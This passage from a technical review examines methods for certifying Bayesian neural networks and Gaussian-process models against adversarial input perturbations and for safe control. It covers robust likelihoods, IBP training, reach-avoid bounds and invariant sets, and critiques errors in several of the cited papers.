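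Generalised Bayesian inference offers a better justification. In *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that the ordinary posterior minimises the expected negative log-likelihood plus the divergence from the prior. Replacing the negative log-likelihood with another loss gives a Gibbs posterior, proportional to the prior times $e^{-\text{loss}}$. The loss doesn't have to come from a probability model. They note several ways to insert a worst case, depending on which terms one normalises. These give different robust posteriors, although all agree when the permitted perturbation is zero.

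On this view, $\lambda$ and $\eta$ reflect how much the user cares about robustness. Certificates remain valid because they apply to whatever distribution over weights training produces. But the spread of that distribution now depends on the user's preference as well as on what the data leave uncertain, which weakens the case for using it as a measure of uncertainty.

The robust likelihood at least defines a single posterior, because it lies between 0 and 1, so its product with a proper prior can be normalised. An earlier method, Ye and Zhu's Bayesian Adversarial Learning (2018), does not. It alternates between sampling weights and sampling perturbed data, and Arce and colleagues prove that no joint distribution is consistent with both sampling rules.

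### Certified accuracy on images

Wicker and colleagues tested five ways of approximating the posterior: HMC, three forms of VI, and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that gradient descent passes through. They used a network with one hidden layer of 512 units for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10 they report only SWAG and two forms of VI because the other methods did not reach reasonable accuracy. The table gives the best certified accuracy, which is the share of test images for which they proved that no permitted perturbation causes a wrong answer.

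| Dataset | Change per pixel | Best certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | about 75% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | about 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | about 50% |

With the standard likelihood, certified accuracy was zero on MNIST and close to zero on CIFAR-10. When the network was trained for certifiable robustness, its clean accuracy on MNIST was similar to that of standard training. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was only around 60%, and most of the images it classified correctly also had a certificate.

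A change of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, four times the largest change in the 2020 experiments on $P_{\text{safe}}$. The CIFAR-10 certificates cover a change of only one grey level, while common targets in certified training of ordinary networks are two and eight levels (2/255 and 8/255).

For comparison, Wicker and colleagues trained a second set of networks using a ten-step gradient attack, instead of IBP, to estimate the worst case. On MNIST these networks resisted about 80% of attacks, roughly the same as the IBP-trained ones, but their certified accuracy was still zero. IBP training may therefore do more to make robustness provable than to reduce how often attacks succeed. It also helped when they verified the networks with linear bounds instead of IBP, roughly doubling the average size of the largest perturbation they could certify for each image.

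The choice of $\lambda$ strongly affected some methods. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.25 raised the certified accuracy of one form of VI by about 50 percentage points. Drawing $\epsilon$ from a Rayleigh or an exponential distribution made networks trained against attacks slightly more resistant to them, but worsened the results of IBP training. The exponential distribution may have given weaker certificates because only 37% of its perturbation sizes exceed the tested value of 0.1.

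Wicker and colleagues certify an average over a fixed list of networks drawn from the approximate posterior. They bound each network separately and average the bounds, as with stored HMC samples. The guarantee is sound if the deployed model uses the same list for every prediction, and becomes statistical if the model draws new networks each time. This approach avoids having to find weight boxes that hold enough of a Gaussian posterior, but it doesn't certify the full Gaussian.

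### Uncertainty and computing cost

Wicker and colleagues also report that robust training gives better-calibrated uncertainty. They tested MNIST networks on pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers. After robust training, the MNIST networks' predictions were less confident on clothing and still confident on digits. With standard training, the CIFAR-10 networks' predictions were more confident on house numbers than on the classes they had learned. Robust training reversed this for both forms of VI, but not for SWAG.

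Wicker and colleagues compare the spread of predictions on familiar and unfamiliar images. This is weak evidence of calibration, which means that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10, robust training made the networks less certain about both kinds of image. The paper's uncertainty formula averages the entropy of each network's prediction, so it leaves out disagreement between networks. Wicker and colleagues give no proofs about uncertainty in these experiments.

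All the experiments ran on one graphics card, but no training times are reported. IBP carries a midpoint and a half-width through each layer, which takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. Adding the clean prediction brings the forward computation to about three times that of standard training. A ten-step attack needs ten forward and ten backward passes, so IBP training should take less computation than training against such an attack. Averaging over a continuous $p_\epsilon$ multiplies the computation for IBP by the number of sizes drawn, which was ten in these experiments.

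### Training on attacked inputs

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) had already combined Bayesian networks with adversarial training in *Adv-BNN*. Their method alternates between changing the training images with a gradient attack to increase the loss and adjusting the distribution over weights to reduce the loss on the changed images. They tested it on CIFAR-10, STL-10 (another set of photographs in ten classes) and 143 classes from ImageNet, and reported significantly better resistance to attack than with ordinary adversarial training.

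Training on attacked images does not certify robustness. It can raise the label's probability on those images by making the attack less effective, without raising the true minimum probability over all allowed perturbations. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives a lower bound on that minimum, so if training raises the bound to 0.6, the minimum must be at least 0.6.

*Comment on "Adv-BNN"* (2019) also disputes the measured advantage. A Bayesian network draws new weights for each prediction, so an attack that computes each step from a single draw follows a noisy gradient. The comment instead uses an attack that averages the gradient over several draws. On STL-10, Adv-BNN was not significantly more robust to this attack than the non-Bayesian network. Training with the stronger attack improved Adv-BNN, so combining the two methods may still be sound. But the original comparison overstated the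 benefit, much as weak attacks inflated the results that Feng and colleagues later corrected.

### An attacker who acts at random

Arce and colleagues keep the idea of a changed likelihood but drop the worst case. They describe the attacker as a random channel, a probability distribution over the altered input $x'$ given the original $x$ and the weights. The likelihood of a label is its average probability over the channel,

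$$p(y \mid x, w) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \mid x, w}\big[p(y \mid x', w)\big].$$

If the channel leaves the image unchanged half the time and otherwise applies an attack that lowers the label's probability from 0.9 to 0.4, the likelihood is again 0.65. The label probabilities now add up to 1, provided that the channel doesn't depend on the true label. Gradient attacks used in training often depend on it. Ordinary adversarial training is the limiting case with one fixed attack and one weight vector.

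To train the model, Arce and colleagues move the logarithm inside the average. This raises the example's loss from 0.431 to 0.511 and removes the limit on how much one image can contribute. They tested several channels on MNIST with attacks of Euclidean length 2, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.07. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | No attack | 50-step gradient attack |
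|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayesian network | 96 | 6 |
| Adversarial training with a one-step attack | 87 | 14 |
| One-step attack with added random noise | 96 | 67 |
| Mixture of attacks | 97 | 70 |
| Attacks from a second, learned network | 96 | 60 |

They also tried a defence that leaves training unchanged and infers the original image from the altered one at prediction time. It scored 89% without an attack and 81% under attack, but it needs the whole training set for every prediction.

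These are all measured accuracies, so a stronger attack could lower them. The large difference between the second and third rows is surprising, since both methods train on a mixture of clean images and one-step attacks. Adversarial training lost nine points of clean accuracy, so this baseline may have been poorly tuned. The high accuracies in the table are not certified, although randomised smoothing, a special case of the prediction-time defence, does provide certificates.

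### A guarantee about future data

All the certificates so far concern particular inputs. Sabanayagam and colleagues instead bound the average loss on new data when an adversary may alter every new input. They do this for linear regression, where the worst case has an exact formula. If the model predicts $\theta^\top x$ and the adversary can move $x$ by a Euclidean distance of at most $\delta$, the prediction error grows from $|y - \theta^\top x|$ to

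$$|y - \theta^\top x| + \delta \|\theta\|.$$

With an error of 0.5, $\|\theta\| = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.36. Using the larger error in the Gaussian loss gives the robust posterior $q_\delta$.

The guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the expected loss of a distribution over models. Write $R_\delta$ for the average adversarial loss on new data and $r_\delta$ for the average on the $n$ training points. With probability at least $1-\beta$ over the choice of training data,

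$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q_\delta}[R_\delta(\theta)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q_\delta}[r_\delta(\theta)] + \frac{\text{KL}(q_\delta \,\|\, \pi) + \ln(1/\beta)}{n} + \frac{s^2}{2(1-c)}.$$

KL is the divergence of the posterior from the prior $\pi$. The constants $s^2$ and $c$ limit how widely the loss can vary, and they grow with $\delta$ and the prior variance. Sabanayagam and colleagues then bound the training loss and the divergence together by a formula computable directly from the data.

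The last term doesn't shrink as the training set grows. The paper's synthetic test has five features, noise variance 1/9 and prior variance 0.01. If the inputs have a mean squared length of 1 and $\delta = 0.1$, the last term alone is about 7.6, while the adversarial loss of the true parameters is below 1. The last term also depends on the length of the true parameter vector, which a user would not normally know. The theorem assumes that the data follow a linear model with Gaussian noise.

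They checked the bounds only on synthetic data. They also measured the loss on test data from seven real datasets with $\delta = 0.1$, and the robust posterior had the lower average adversarial loss on all of them. On the abalone dataset it reduced the adversarial loss from 1.254 to 1.218, while the clean loss rose from 1.159 to 1.173. Several of the other differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The worst case is computed exactly, so these measurements don't depend on the quality of an attack.

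However, the theorem doesn't cover the main real-data results. It requires a small prior variance. The experiments behind those results use $1/d$ for $d$ standardised features, which would be small enough only if the noise variance were above 2, twice the total variance of the standardised labels.

### Random signals instead of random weights

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a network with fixed weights that reconstructs an input from a short, random code. An encoder turns the input into a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of the code, the model draws the code from that Gaussian, and a decoder produces the reconstruction. *Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) trains VAEs with CIVET, a method that, like the robust likelihood, puts a certified worst case into the training loss.

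1. IBP follows the box of perturbed inputs through the encoder and gives a range for every mean and standard deviation.
2. The method finds a box of codes that holds at least a chosen probability, such as 0.95, under every Gaussian within those ranges.
3. IBP follows this box through the decoder and bounds the worst reconstruction error.

For each perturbed input, the error then stays below the bound with probability at least 0.95. The box resembles the weight boxes used to bound $P_{\text{safe}}$, but it has only one dimension per coordinate of the code. With 32 coordinates and a single fixed Gaussian, it needs to extend only 3.2 standard deviations in each direction. The guarantee is weaker than one on $P_{\text{safe}}$ because it holds only if the adversary chooses the input before the model draws the code.

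During training, CIVET uses three boxes, which contain probabilities of 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, and gives the larger boxes less weight. The table shows the mean squared reconstruction error on test images. The certified errors are upper bounds that hold with probability 0.95, averaged over the test set.

| Dataset and change per pixel | Training | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Standard | 0.0023 | 0.1426 |
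| | On attacked inputs | 0.0025 | 0.0648 |
| | CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0089 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 0.0041 | 0.2098 |
| | On attacked inputs | 0.0043 | 0.0760 |
| | CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0153 |

CIVET reduced the certified error on CIFAR-10 by a factor of almost 14 compared with standard training, but raised the clean error by half. Training with CIVET took 296 minutes, compared with 45 for standard training and 68 for training on attacked inputs. Using a single box cut the training time to 86 minutes and gave a certified error of 0.0219.

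Xu and colleagues also tested a VAE that predicts the state of a wireless channel, measuring quality as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better. With perturbations of up to 25% of the average signal amplitude, CIVET raised the certified value from −2.35 to 13.88 and lowered the clean value from 17.79 to 15.82. An attack reduced the standard model's quality to 5.35 with a perturbation limit of 15%, but only to 14.32 with a limit of 20%. A larger limit permits every smaller perturbation, so the attack at 20% must have missed more damaging perturbations. The certified value for the same model fell steadily as the limit rose.

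## Reaching a goal safely under dynamics learned by a Bayesian network

Each decision a controller makes changes the state from which it makes the next, so a certificate for a single prediction guarantees little about a whole run. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) proved lower bounds on the probability that a whole run succeeds. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) extended this work with new ways of choosing the controller's actions. In both papers, the Bayesian neural network learns from data to predict the controlled system's next state from its current state and the action, which a separate controller picks.

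### The reach-avoid probability

Write $x_k$ for the state after $k$ steps, such as the position and velocity of a vehicle. The controller $\pi$ picks the action $u_k = \pi_k(x_k)$, and the model then gives the next state as

$$x_{k+1} = f^w(x_k, u_k) + v,$$

where $v$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, independent in each coordinate. The goal region is $G$. In this section $S$ is the region through which the system may travel on its way to $G$, and everything outside the two regions, such as an obstacle, is unsafe. The reach-avoid probability for $N$ steps is

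$$P_{\text{reach}}(x_0) = \text{Prob}\big(x_k \in G \text{ for some } k \le N, \text{ and } x_j \in S \text{ for all } j < k\big).$$

Computing this forwards is hard, because after one step the state has a distribution with no explicit formula, and the network would have to process that distribution at the next step. Working backwards avoids the difficulty. Let $V_k(x)$ be the probability of success from state $x$ at time $k$. With no steps left, only goal states succeed, so $V_N$ is 1 on $G$ and 0 elsewhere. At earlier times $V_k$ is still 1 on $G$ and 0 on unsafe states, and on $S$ it is the average value of the next state:

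$$V_k(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_{k+1}\big(f^w(x, \pi_k(x)) + v\big)\big].$$

BNN-DP uses the same kind of recursion to go back through the layers of a network. Here it goes back through time.

### Working backwards from the goal

There are infinitely many states, so the method divides $G$ and $S$ into cells and computes a number $K_k(q)$ for each cell $q$ that is a lower bound on $V_k(x)$ for every state $x$ in the cell. Goal cells get the value 1. The method works backward from the last time step to the first, and at each step it does the following for every other cell.

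1. It draws a weight vector from the posterior and widens it into a box.
2. It propagates the whole cell, the controller's actions on that cell and the weight box through the network, which gives a box of possible next states.
3. It widens this box by $\epsilon$ in every direction to allow for noise.
4. It looks up the lowest value of any cell that the widened box touches. If the box touches an unsafe state, that value is 0.

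Each weight box then contributes its posterior probability multiplied by this lowest value. If $H_i$ is the collection of boxes credited with the value $v_i$, and no two boxes overlap, the bound for a cell with $n$ state coordinates is

$$K_k(q) = \eta^n \sum_i v_i\, P(H_i).$$

The factor $\eta^n$ accounts for the noise. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no finite box of next states can contain all of it. The method picks a probability $\eta$, sets $\epsilon$ so that the noise in one coordinate stays within $\epsilon$ with that probability, and counts any larger noise as a failure. The experiments use $\eta = 0.99$, which makes $\epsilon$ about $2.6\sigma$.

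This loss recurs at every step. With four state coordinates, the factor per step is $0.99^4 = 0.961$, so a state at least ten steps from the goal can't get a bound above 0.67, however good the controller is. Raising $\eta$ to 0.9999 would increase that limit to 0.996, but $\epsilon$ would grow to $3.9\sigma$, and each weight box would have to pass the check under more noise.

For a small example, take three cells in a row, $A$, $B$ and $G$, with one state coordinate, where leaving the row is unsafe. The controller pushes gently to the right. Suppose the verifier finds that

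- from $B$, boxes with 0.90 of the posterior send the whole cell into $G$, and boxes with another 0.06 keep it in $B$;
- from $A$, boxes with 0.80 of the posterior send the whole cell into $B$.

With one step left, only a move into $G$ counts, so $B$ has value $0.99 \times 0.90 = 0.891$ and $A$ has value 0. With two steps left, the value of $A$ is $0.99 \times 0.80 \times 0.891 = 0.706$. The value of $B$ rises to $0.99 \times (0.90 + 0.06 \times 0.891) = 0.944$, because when a network keeps the system in $B$, the system now has another step to reach $G$.

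| Steps left | $A$ | $B$ | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.891 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.706 | 0.944 | 1 |

The published algorithm simplifies the sum by using a single threshold for each cell. It keeps only boxes whose lowest value reaches the threshold, and counts each of them at the threshold. For $B$ with two steps left, a threshold of 1 gives 0.891 and a threshold of 0.891 gives 0.847. Both are sound lower bounds, but the full sum gives a tighter one. Wicker and colleagues set the threshold to the highest value found in nearby cells.

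### Choosing the actions

The same recursion can choose the controller. At each cell and time step, one computes the bound for every candidate action and keeps the action with the highest bound. Suppose the controller in $A$ can also push hard, and boxes with 0.60 of the posterior then send the whole cell straight into $G$, while the rest may overshoot. With one step left, the hard push gives a bound of 0.594 and the gentle push gives 0. With two steps left, the gentle push is better, with a bound of 0.706, so the best action depends on the time remaining as well as on the state.

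The result maximises the certified bound, which is not necessarily the same as maximising the true probability. But the true probability is at least as high as the bound, so raising the bound raises what the user can rely on. (The printed formula for this step multiplies each probability by the upper end of its range of values, apparently by mistake, since only the lower end gives a sound bound.)

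A table of actions needs one entry per cell and time step. If each of $n$ state coordinates has $m$ intervals and each of $c$ action coordinates has $t$, the method computes about $N m^n t^c$ bounds. For larger problems, Wicker and colleagues train a neural network as the controller for each time step, starting from the last. They draw several networks from the posterior and predict the next state under the controller's action. The training loss rewards predictions close to cells with a high value at the next time step and penalises predictions close to cells with a low value, weighting the second term three times as heavily. The loss as printed has the signs of a score to be maximised. To make the controller robust, they apply the loss to the worst state near each training state, using differentiable interval bounds.

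Their earlier approach, from 2021, was more direct. The certified bound is differentiable, so they adjusted the controller's weights by gradient steps that raise the bound together with the ordinary reward. Neither approach is guaranteed to find the best controller, but this doesn't affect soundness, because one can run the backward recursion again on the finished controller.

### Certified and simulated probabilities

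The 2021 experiments used variational inference and networks with one hidden layer of 64 or 128 units. The table compares the certified bounds with the share of successes in 100 simulated runs. The simple navigation task is to reach a region near the origin, and the zigzag task requires the vehicle to steer between five triangular obstacles.

| Task and vehicle | State coordinates | Original controller: simulated | Certified | New controller: simulated | Certified |
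|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation, sliding puck | 4 | 0.738 | 0.444 | 0.986 | 0.960 |
| Zigzag, car | 3 | 1.00 | 0.786 | 1.00 | 0.855 |
| Simple navigation, hovercraft | 5 | 1.00 | 0.668 | 1.00 | 0.971 |

Choosing actions by the bound narrowed the gap between the two probabilities to about 0.03 for the puck and the hovercraft. For the puck, it also improved the controller, which had not pushed hard enough in one direction. However, the comparison covers only starting states near the goal, and the simulations follow the learned model, so they test how tight the bounds are and not how well the model matches a real vehicle. Farther from the goal, the bounds could be useless. On a course with one obstacle, the cells directly behind the obstacle got a bound of 0, although simulated runs from there reached the goal safely.

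The 2021 abstract mentions problems with more than 10 dimensions, but the only such problem is a simulated robot car, which has 25 dimensions according to the text and 23 state coordinates according to the appendix. Wicker and colleagues certified a single step for this car, requiring only that the action not move it away from the goal. In the tests over several steps, the robot with the largest state was ball-shaped and had 8 coordinates, and they divided only the coordinates that mattered for safety into cells.

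In the 2023 experiments, a puck with four state coordinates moved around three obstacle layouts. The model had one hidden layer of 50 units and an HMC posterior. "Certified share" is the proportion of cells with a bound above zero.

| Layout | Controller | Simulated success | Average bound | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | Learned | 0.789 | 0.212 | 0.639 |
| | Chosen by the bound | 0.94 | 0.789 | 0.808 |
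| Three obstacles | Learned | 0.805 | 0.192 | 0.484 |
| | Chosen by the bound | 0.94 | 0.597 | 0.624 |
| Zigzag | Learned | 0.815 | 0.189 | 0.193 |
| | Chosen by the bound | 1.00 | 0.710 | 0.910 |

The average bound rose by a factor of 3.1 to 3.8. The paper's introduction gives certified probabilities "eight to nine times higher" in one navigation task, but the table doesn't support that figure.

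Training the model and the first controller took about 10 minutes. Certifying 50 time steps took 6 hours on 90 processor cores, and choosing the actions took 8 hours. Two of the three layouts used a grid of $35 \times 35 \times 5 \times 5$, or 30,625 cells. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state coordinates, which is the main obstacle to larger problems.

To test larger states, Wicker and colleagues again limited the horizon to one step and moved the goal as the puck advanced. With 48 dimensions, they still obtained a bound of about 0.5. If all 48 were state coordinates, the noise factor alone would have limited the bound to 0.62.

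The bounds were smaller for deeper models. With 12 units per layer, the average bound fell from 0.811 for one hidden layer to 0.763 for two and 0.621 for three. Drawing more weight vectors raised the three-layer average to 0.867 and took 1.5 times as long, so much of the drop came from having too few draws.

The bound also depended on the approximate posterior. On the layout with one obstacle, the learned controller had an average bound of 0.399 under variational inference and 0.212 under HMC. The variational model was five to ten times less uncertain about the dynamics, and Wicker and colleagues note that variational inference tends to underestimate uncertainty, so its higher bound may reflect overconfidence. When they used the bound to choose actions, the averages were similar, at 0.762 under variational inference and 0.789 under HMC.

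Some of the published averages are too high for the stated settings. With $\eta = 0.99$ and four coordinates, no cell outside the goal can have a bound above 0.961, but the improved controller for one obstacle averages $0.789/0.808 = 0.976$ over the certified cells. Goal cells count as 1, but they would have to make up about a third of the grid to raise the average that far, even if every other certified cell were one step from the goal. The hovercraft's 0.971 also exceeds its ceiling of 0.951. Either $\eta$ was closer to 1 than stated or the calculation left out the noise factor. The 2021 bounds that add up the probabilities of boxes of Gaussian weights may also be too high for another reason, since the code may share the error that Batten and colleagues found in the 2020 program. The HMC results don't depend on that calculation.

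### A new network at every step

The recursion averages over the posterior at every step, as if the system drew a new network each time. Wicker and colleagues state this in a remark and describe it as common in the literature. The 2021 paper uses the same equations. But a real vehicle obeys one set of physical laws throughout a run, and the posterior describes uncertainty about which laws those are. Drawing a new network at every step turns this uncertainty into noise that can cancel out.

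Suppose a system starts at 0 and drifts by either $+1$ or $-1$ per step, and both are equally likely given the data. The system is safe while $|x|$ is below 3. If the drift is fixed, the system reaches 3 or $-3$ at the third step either way, so the probability of staying safe for three steps is 0. If the model instead redraws the drift at each step, the system becomes unsafe within three steps only if all three draws agree. This has probability $2/8$, so the system stays safe with probability 0.75. A lower bound of 0.75 would therefore be valid for the model that redraws the drift, but invalid for a system with either fixed drift.

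Redrawing can also underestimate the probability of safety. If 90% of the networks keep a system safe forever and the other 10% make it fail at the first step, the probability of safety under a fixed law is 0.9 for any number of steps. With redrawing, it is $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12, after 20 steps. The redrawn probability is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the fixed one.

In the three-cell example, 0.80 of the posterior moves $A$ into $B$ and 0.90 moves $B$ into $G$. If the weights are redrawn at each step, these probabilities multiply. Under a fixed law, the same network has to make both moves, so the bound depends on the overlap between the two sets of weights, which could hold between 0.70 and 0.80 of the posterior. After allowing for noise at both steps, the bound for $A$ would be between 0.686 and 0.784, compared with 0.706 under redrawing. The difference is small here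 because most networks make both moves, and it should become negligible with enough data. It matters most over long runs and where the model is unsure, and a certificate would also be most useful in those cases.

A method for dynamics that stay fixed during a run could follow each weight box through the entire run and count it only if every network in the box succeeds. But interval bounds would grow looser with each step, because they would let the weights vary again every time. The 2021 paper discusses approximate posteriors, loose bounds and the number of cells as limitations, but not redrawing the weights.

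### Safety for unlimited time

In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner and colleagues use the Bayesian neural network as the controller rather than as a model of the system's dynamics, which are known and free of noise. They want every possible run to be safe forever, and argue that a 99.9% guarantee is not enough for a fleet of millions of vehicles.

A Gaussian posterior usually can't satisfy this, because it gives some probability to extreme weights. For example, the system $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k$ with the controller $u_k = -w x_k$ follows $x_{k+1} = (1-w)x_k$. Any $w$ between 0 and 2 keeps $x$ within $[-1, 1]$ if it starts there, but with $w = 2.1$, a state of 1 moves to $-1.1$. If the posterior for $w$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25, such weights are rare but possible. Rejecting every draw outside a box around the mean, such as $[0.25, 1.75]$, removes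 them.

The proof relies on an invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system cannot leave in one step under any weight vector in the box. A system that starts in the set therefore never leaves it. In the example, $[-1, 1]$ is an invariant for $w$ in $[0.25, 1.75]$. Because the one-step condition holds for every weight vector in the box, the proof covers a controller that draws new weights at each step as well as one that keeps the same weights for the whole run.

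For more complicated systems, Lechner and colleagues use a second neural network with fixed weights to represent the invariant set. Its output is positive or zero inside the set and negative outside. They find this network by alternating between training it and checking it.

1. They train the second network on examples of starting states, which belong inside, and unsafe states, which belong outside.
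2. A mixed-integer solver searches for a violation of the three properties, for example a state inside the set and a weight vector in the box that together lead outside.
3. If the solver finds one, they add it to the training data and train again. If it proves that none exists, the set is an invariant and the controller is safe.

When a step leads from inside the set to outside, the set can either shrink to exclude the first state or grow to include the second. The loss multiplies one penalty for each correction, so either one reduces it to zero. If the search does not succeed within a time limit, the algorithm returns "unsafe". This result does not prove that the weight set is unsafe, and the paper leaves such proofs to future work.

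Lechner and colleagues tested controllers with 16 hidden units. Some were Bayesian in every layer, and others had fixed weights in the first layer. The table shows the running time and the widest box they could prove safe, in standard deviations either side of the means.

| Task | State variables | First layer fixed | All layers Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | 2 | 2 (760 s) | 0.5 (96 s) |
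| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 2 (40 s) | 1.5 (877 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 3 | 2 (154 s) | 1.5 (225 s) |

These results depended on retraining, without which the search failed in five of the six cases. They also used simulated runs to label extra training states as safe or unsafe. Without those labels, neither collision-avoidance controller could be proved safe.

A fully Bayesian pendulum controller with two inputs and one output has 65 weights and biases, and a box of 1.5 standard deviations holds only about 0.00009 of its posterior. Within that box, each weight still keeps 74% of its original standard deviation, so the networks can still give different outputs. At 0.5 standard deviations, as in the linear system, each weight keeps only 28%.

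The method can't be extended directly to the noisy models of Wicker and colleagues. With Gaussian noise at every step, the system will eventually leave any bounded set, so safety can't be guaranteed forever by finding a set it stays in. For those models, one has to limit the time period, assume bounded noise or accept a probability of safety below 1.

### Dynamics learned by a Gaussian process

A parallel line of work learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes. *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2022) builds on the group's conference paper, *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2020). The group assumes that the next state is a fixed but unknown function $f$ of the current state and one of finitely many actions. The data are noisy measurements of $f$.

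The Gaussian process here serves as a method of estimation, and $f$ need not be a random draw from it. A theorem from the literature on learning with kernels bounds the error of the posterior mean $\mu$ in terms of the posterior standard deviation:

$$\text{Prob}\big(|\mu(x) - f(x)| \le \beta(\delta)\,\bar\sigma(x) \ \text{ for all } x\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The multiplier $\beta(\delta)$ grows as $\delta$ shrinks. It also depends on the measurement noise, the amount of data and the norm of $f$, which measures how irregular $f$ is relative to the kernel.

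Jackson and colleagues divide the states into cells and use branch and bound to enclose the posterior mean and variance over each one. They then compute an interval for the probability of moving from each cell to every other. Suppose the mean sends a whole cell into $[1.2, 1.7]$, and the target cell is $[1, 2]$. If the error is at most 0.2 with probability 0.98, the probability of landing in the target is between 0.98 and 1. The neighboring cell, $[2, 3]$, is 0.3 away from the range of the mean. If the error is at most 0.3 with probability 0.995, the probability of landing there is between 0 and 0.005. If the mean sends the cell into $[1.8, 2.1]$ instead, the interval for both $[1, 2]$ and $[2, 3]$ is 0 to 1, which is uninformative.

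The result is an interval Markov decision process, a finite-state model whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in intervals. A backward recursion like the one above computes the lowest and highest probability of meeting the specification. At each step, it assumes the worst or best probabilities that the intervals allow, and the worst or best action. With a threshold of 0.95, a cell is certified if its lowest probability is at least 0.95, ruled out if its highest is below 0.95, and undecided otherwise.

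This approach handles the drifting system correctly. If the data fit a drift of $+1$ and a drift of $-1$ equally well, the probability of moving to each neighbour gets the interval from 0 to 1. In the worst case, the system can then drift in the same direction at every step, so the lowest probability of surviving three steps is 0. The intervals count the learning error separately at each step, which can loosen the bound. Along a chain of 20 cells with $\delta = 0.01$, the lower bound falls to $0.99^{20}$, or 0.82. But for one output and one action, the error theorem covers all states at once, so the error bound holds along the whole chain with probability at least 0.99.

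The guarantee has a more serious gap. The theorem requires an upper bound on the norm of $f$, which earlier work often guessed. Jackson and colleagues propose computing one by dividing the largest value of $|f|$ by the square root of the smallest kernel value in the region. This formula is wrong, because a function can be small everywhere and still have a large norm. For the squared exponential kernel with length-scale 1, the function $f(x) = xe^{-x^2/2}$ has norm 1, but on the interval $[-0.1, 0.1]$ the formula gives about 0.1. The proof shows that every entry of a certain matrix is non-negative, but it needs the matrix to be positive semidefinite. The theorem also doesn't cover the linear systems in the experiments, because the only polynomial it covers for this kernel is zero. The rest of the method would be sound with a valid bound on the norm, but a user has to obtain that bound another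 way.

All the experiments use systems with two state coordinates. For a linear system, the share of undecided cells fell as the training set grew from 100 to 2,000 points, with smaller gains towards the end. The largest test, a nonlinear system with 2,000 training points and 16,384 cells, took 91.2 hours on an eight-core machine. Nearly all of that time went into bounding the Gaussian processes over each cell, which took about 20 seconds. The final recursion took only 0.2 seconds in a smaller test with 1,601 cells.

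The certified cells are safe under every possible choice of actions. Jackson and colleagues point out that their model can't be used to design a controller, because a controller would receive only noisy measurements and might be unable to determine which cell the system is in.
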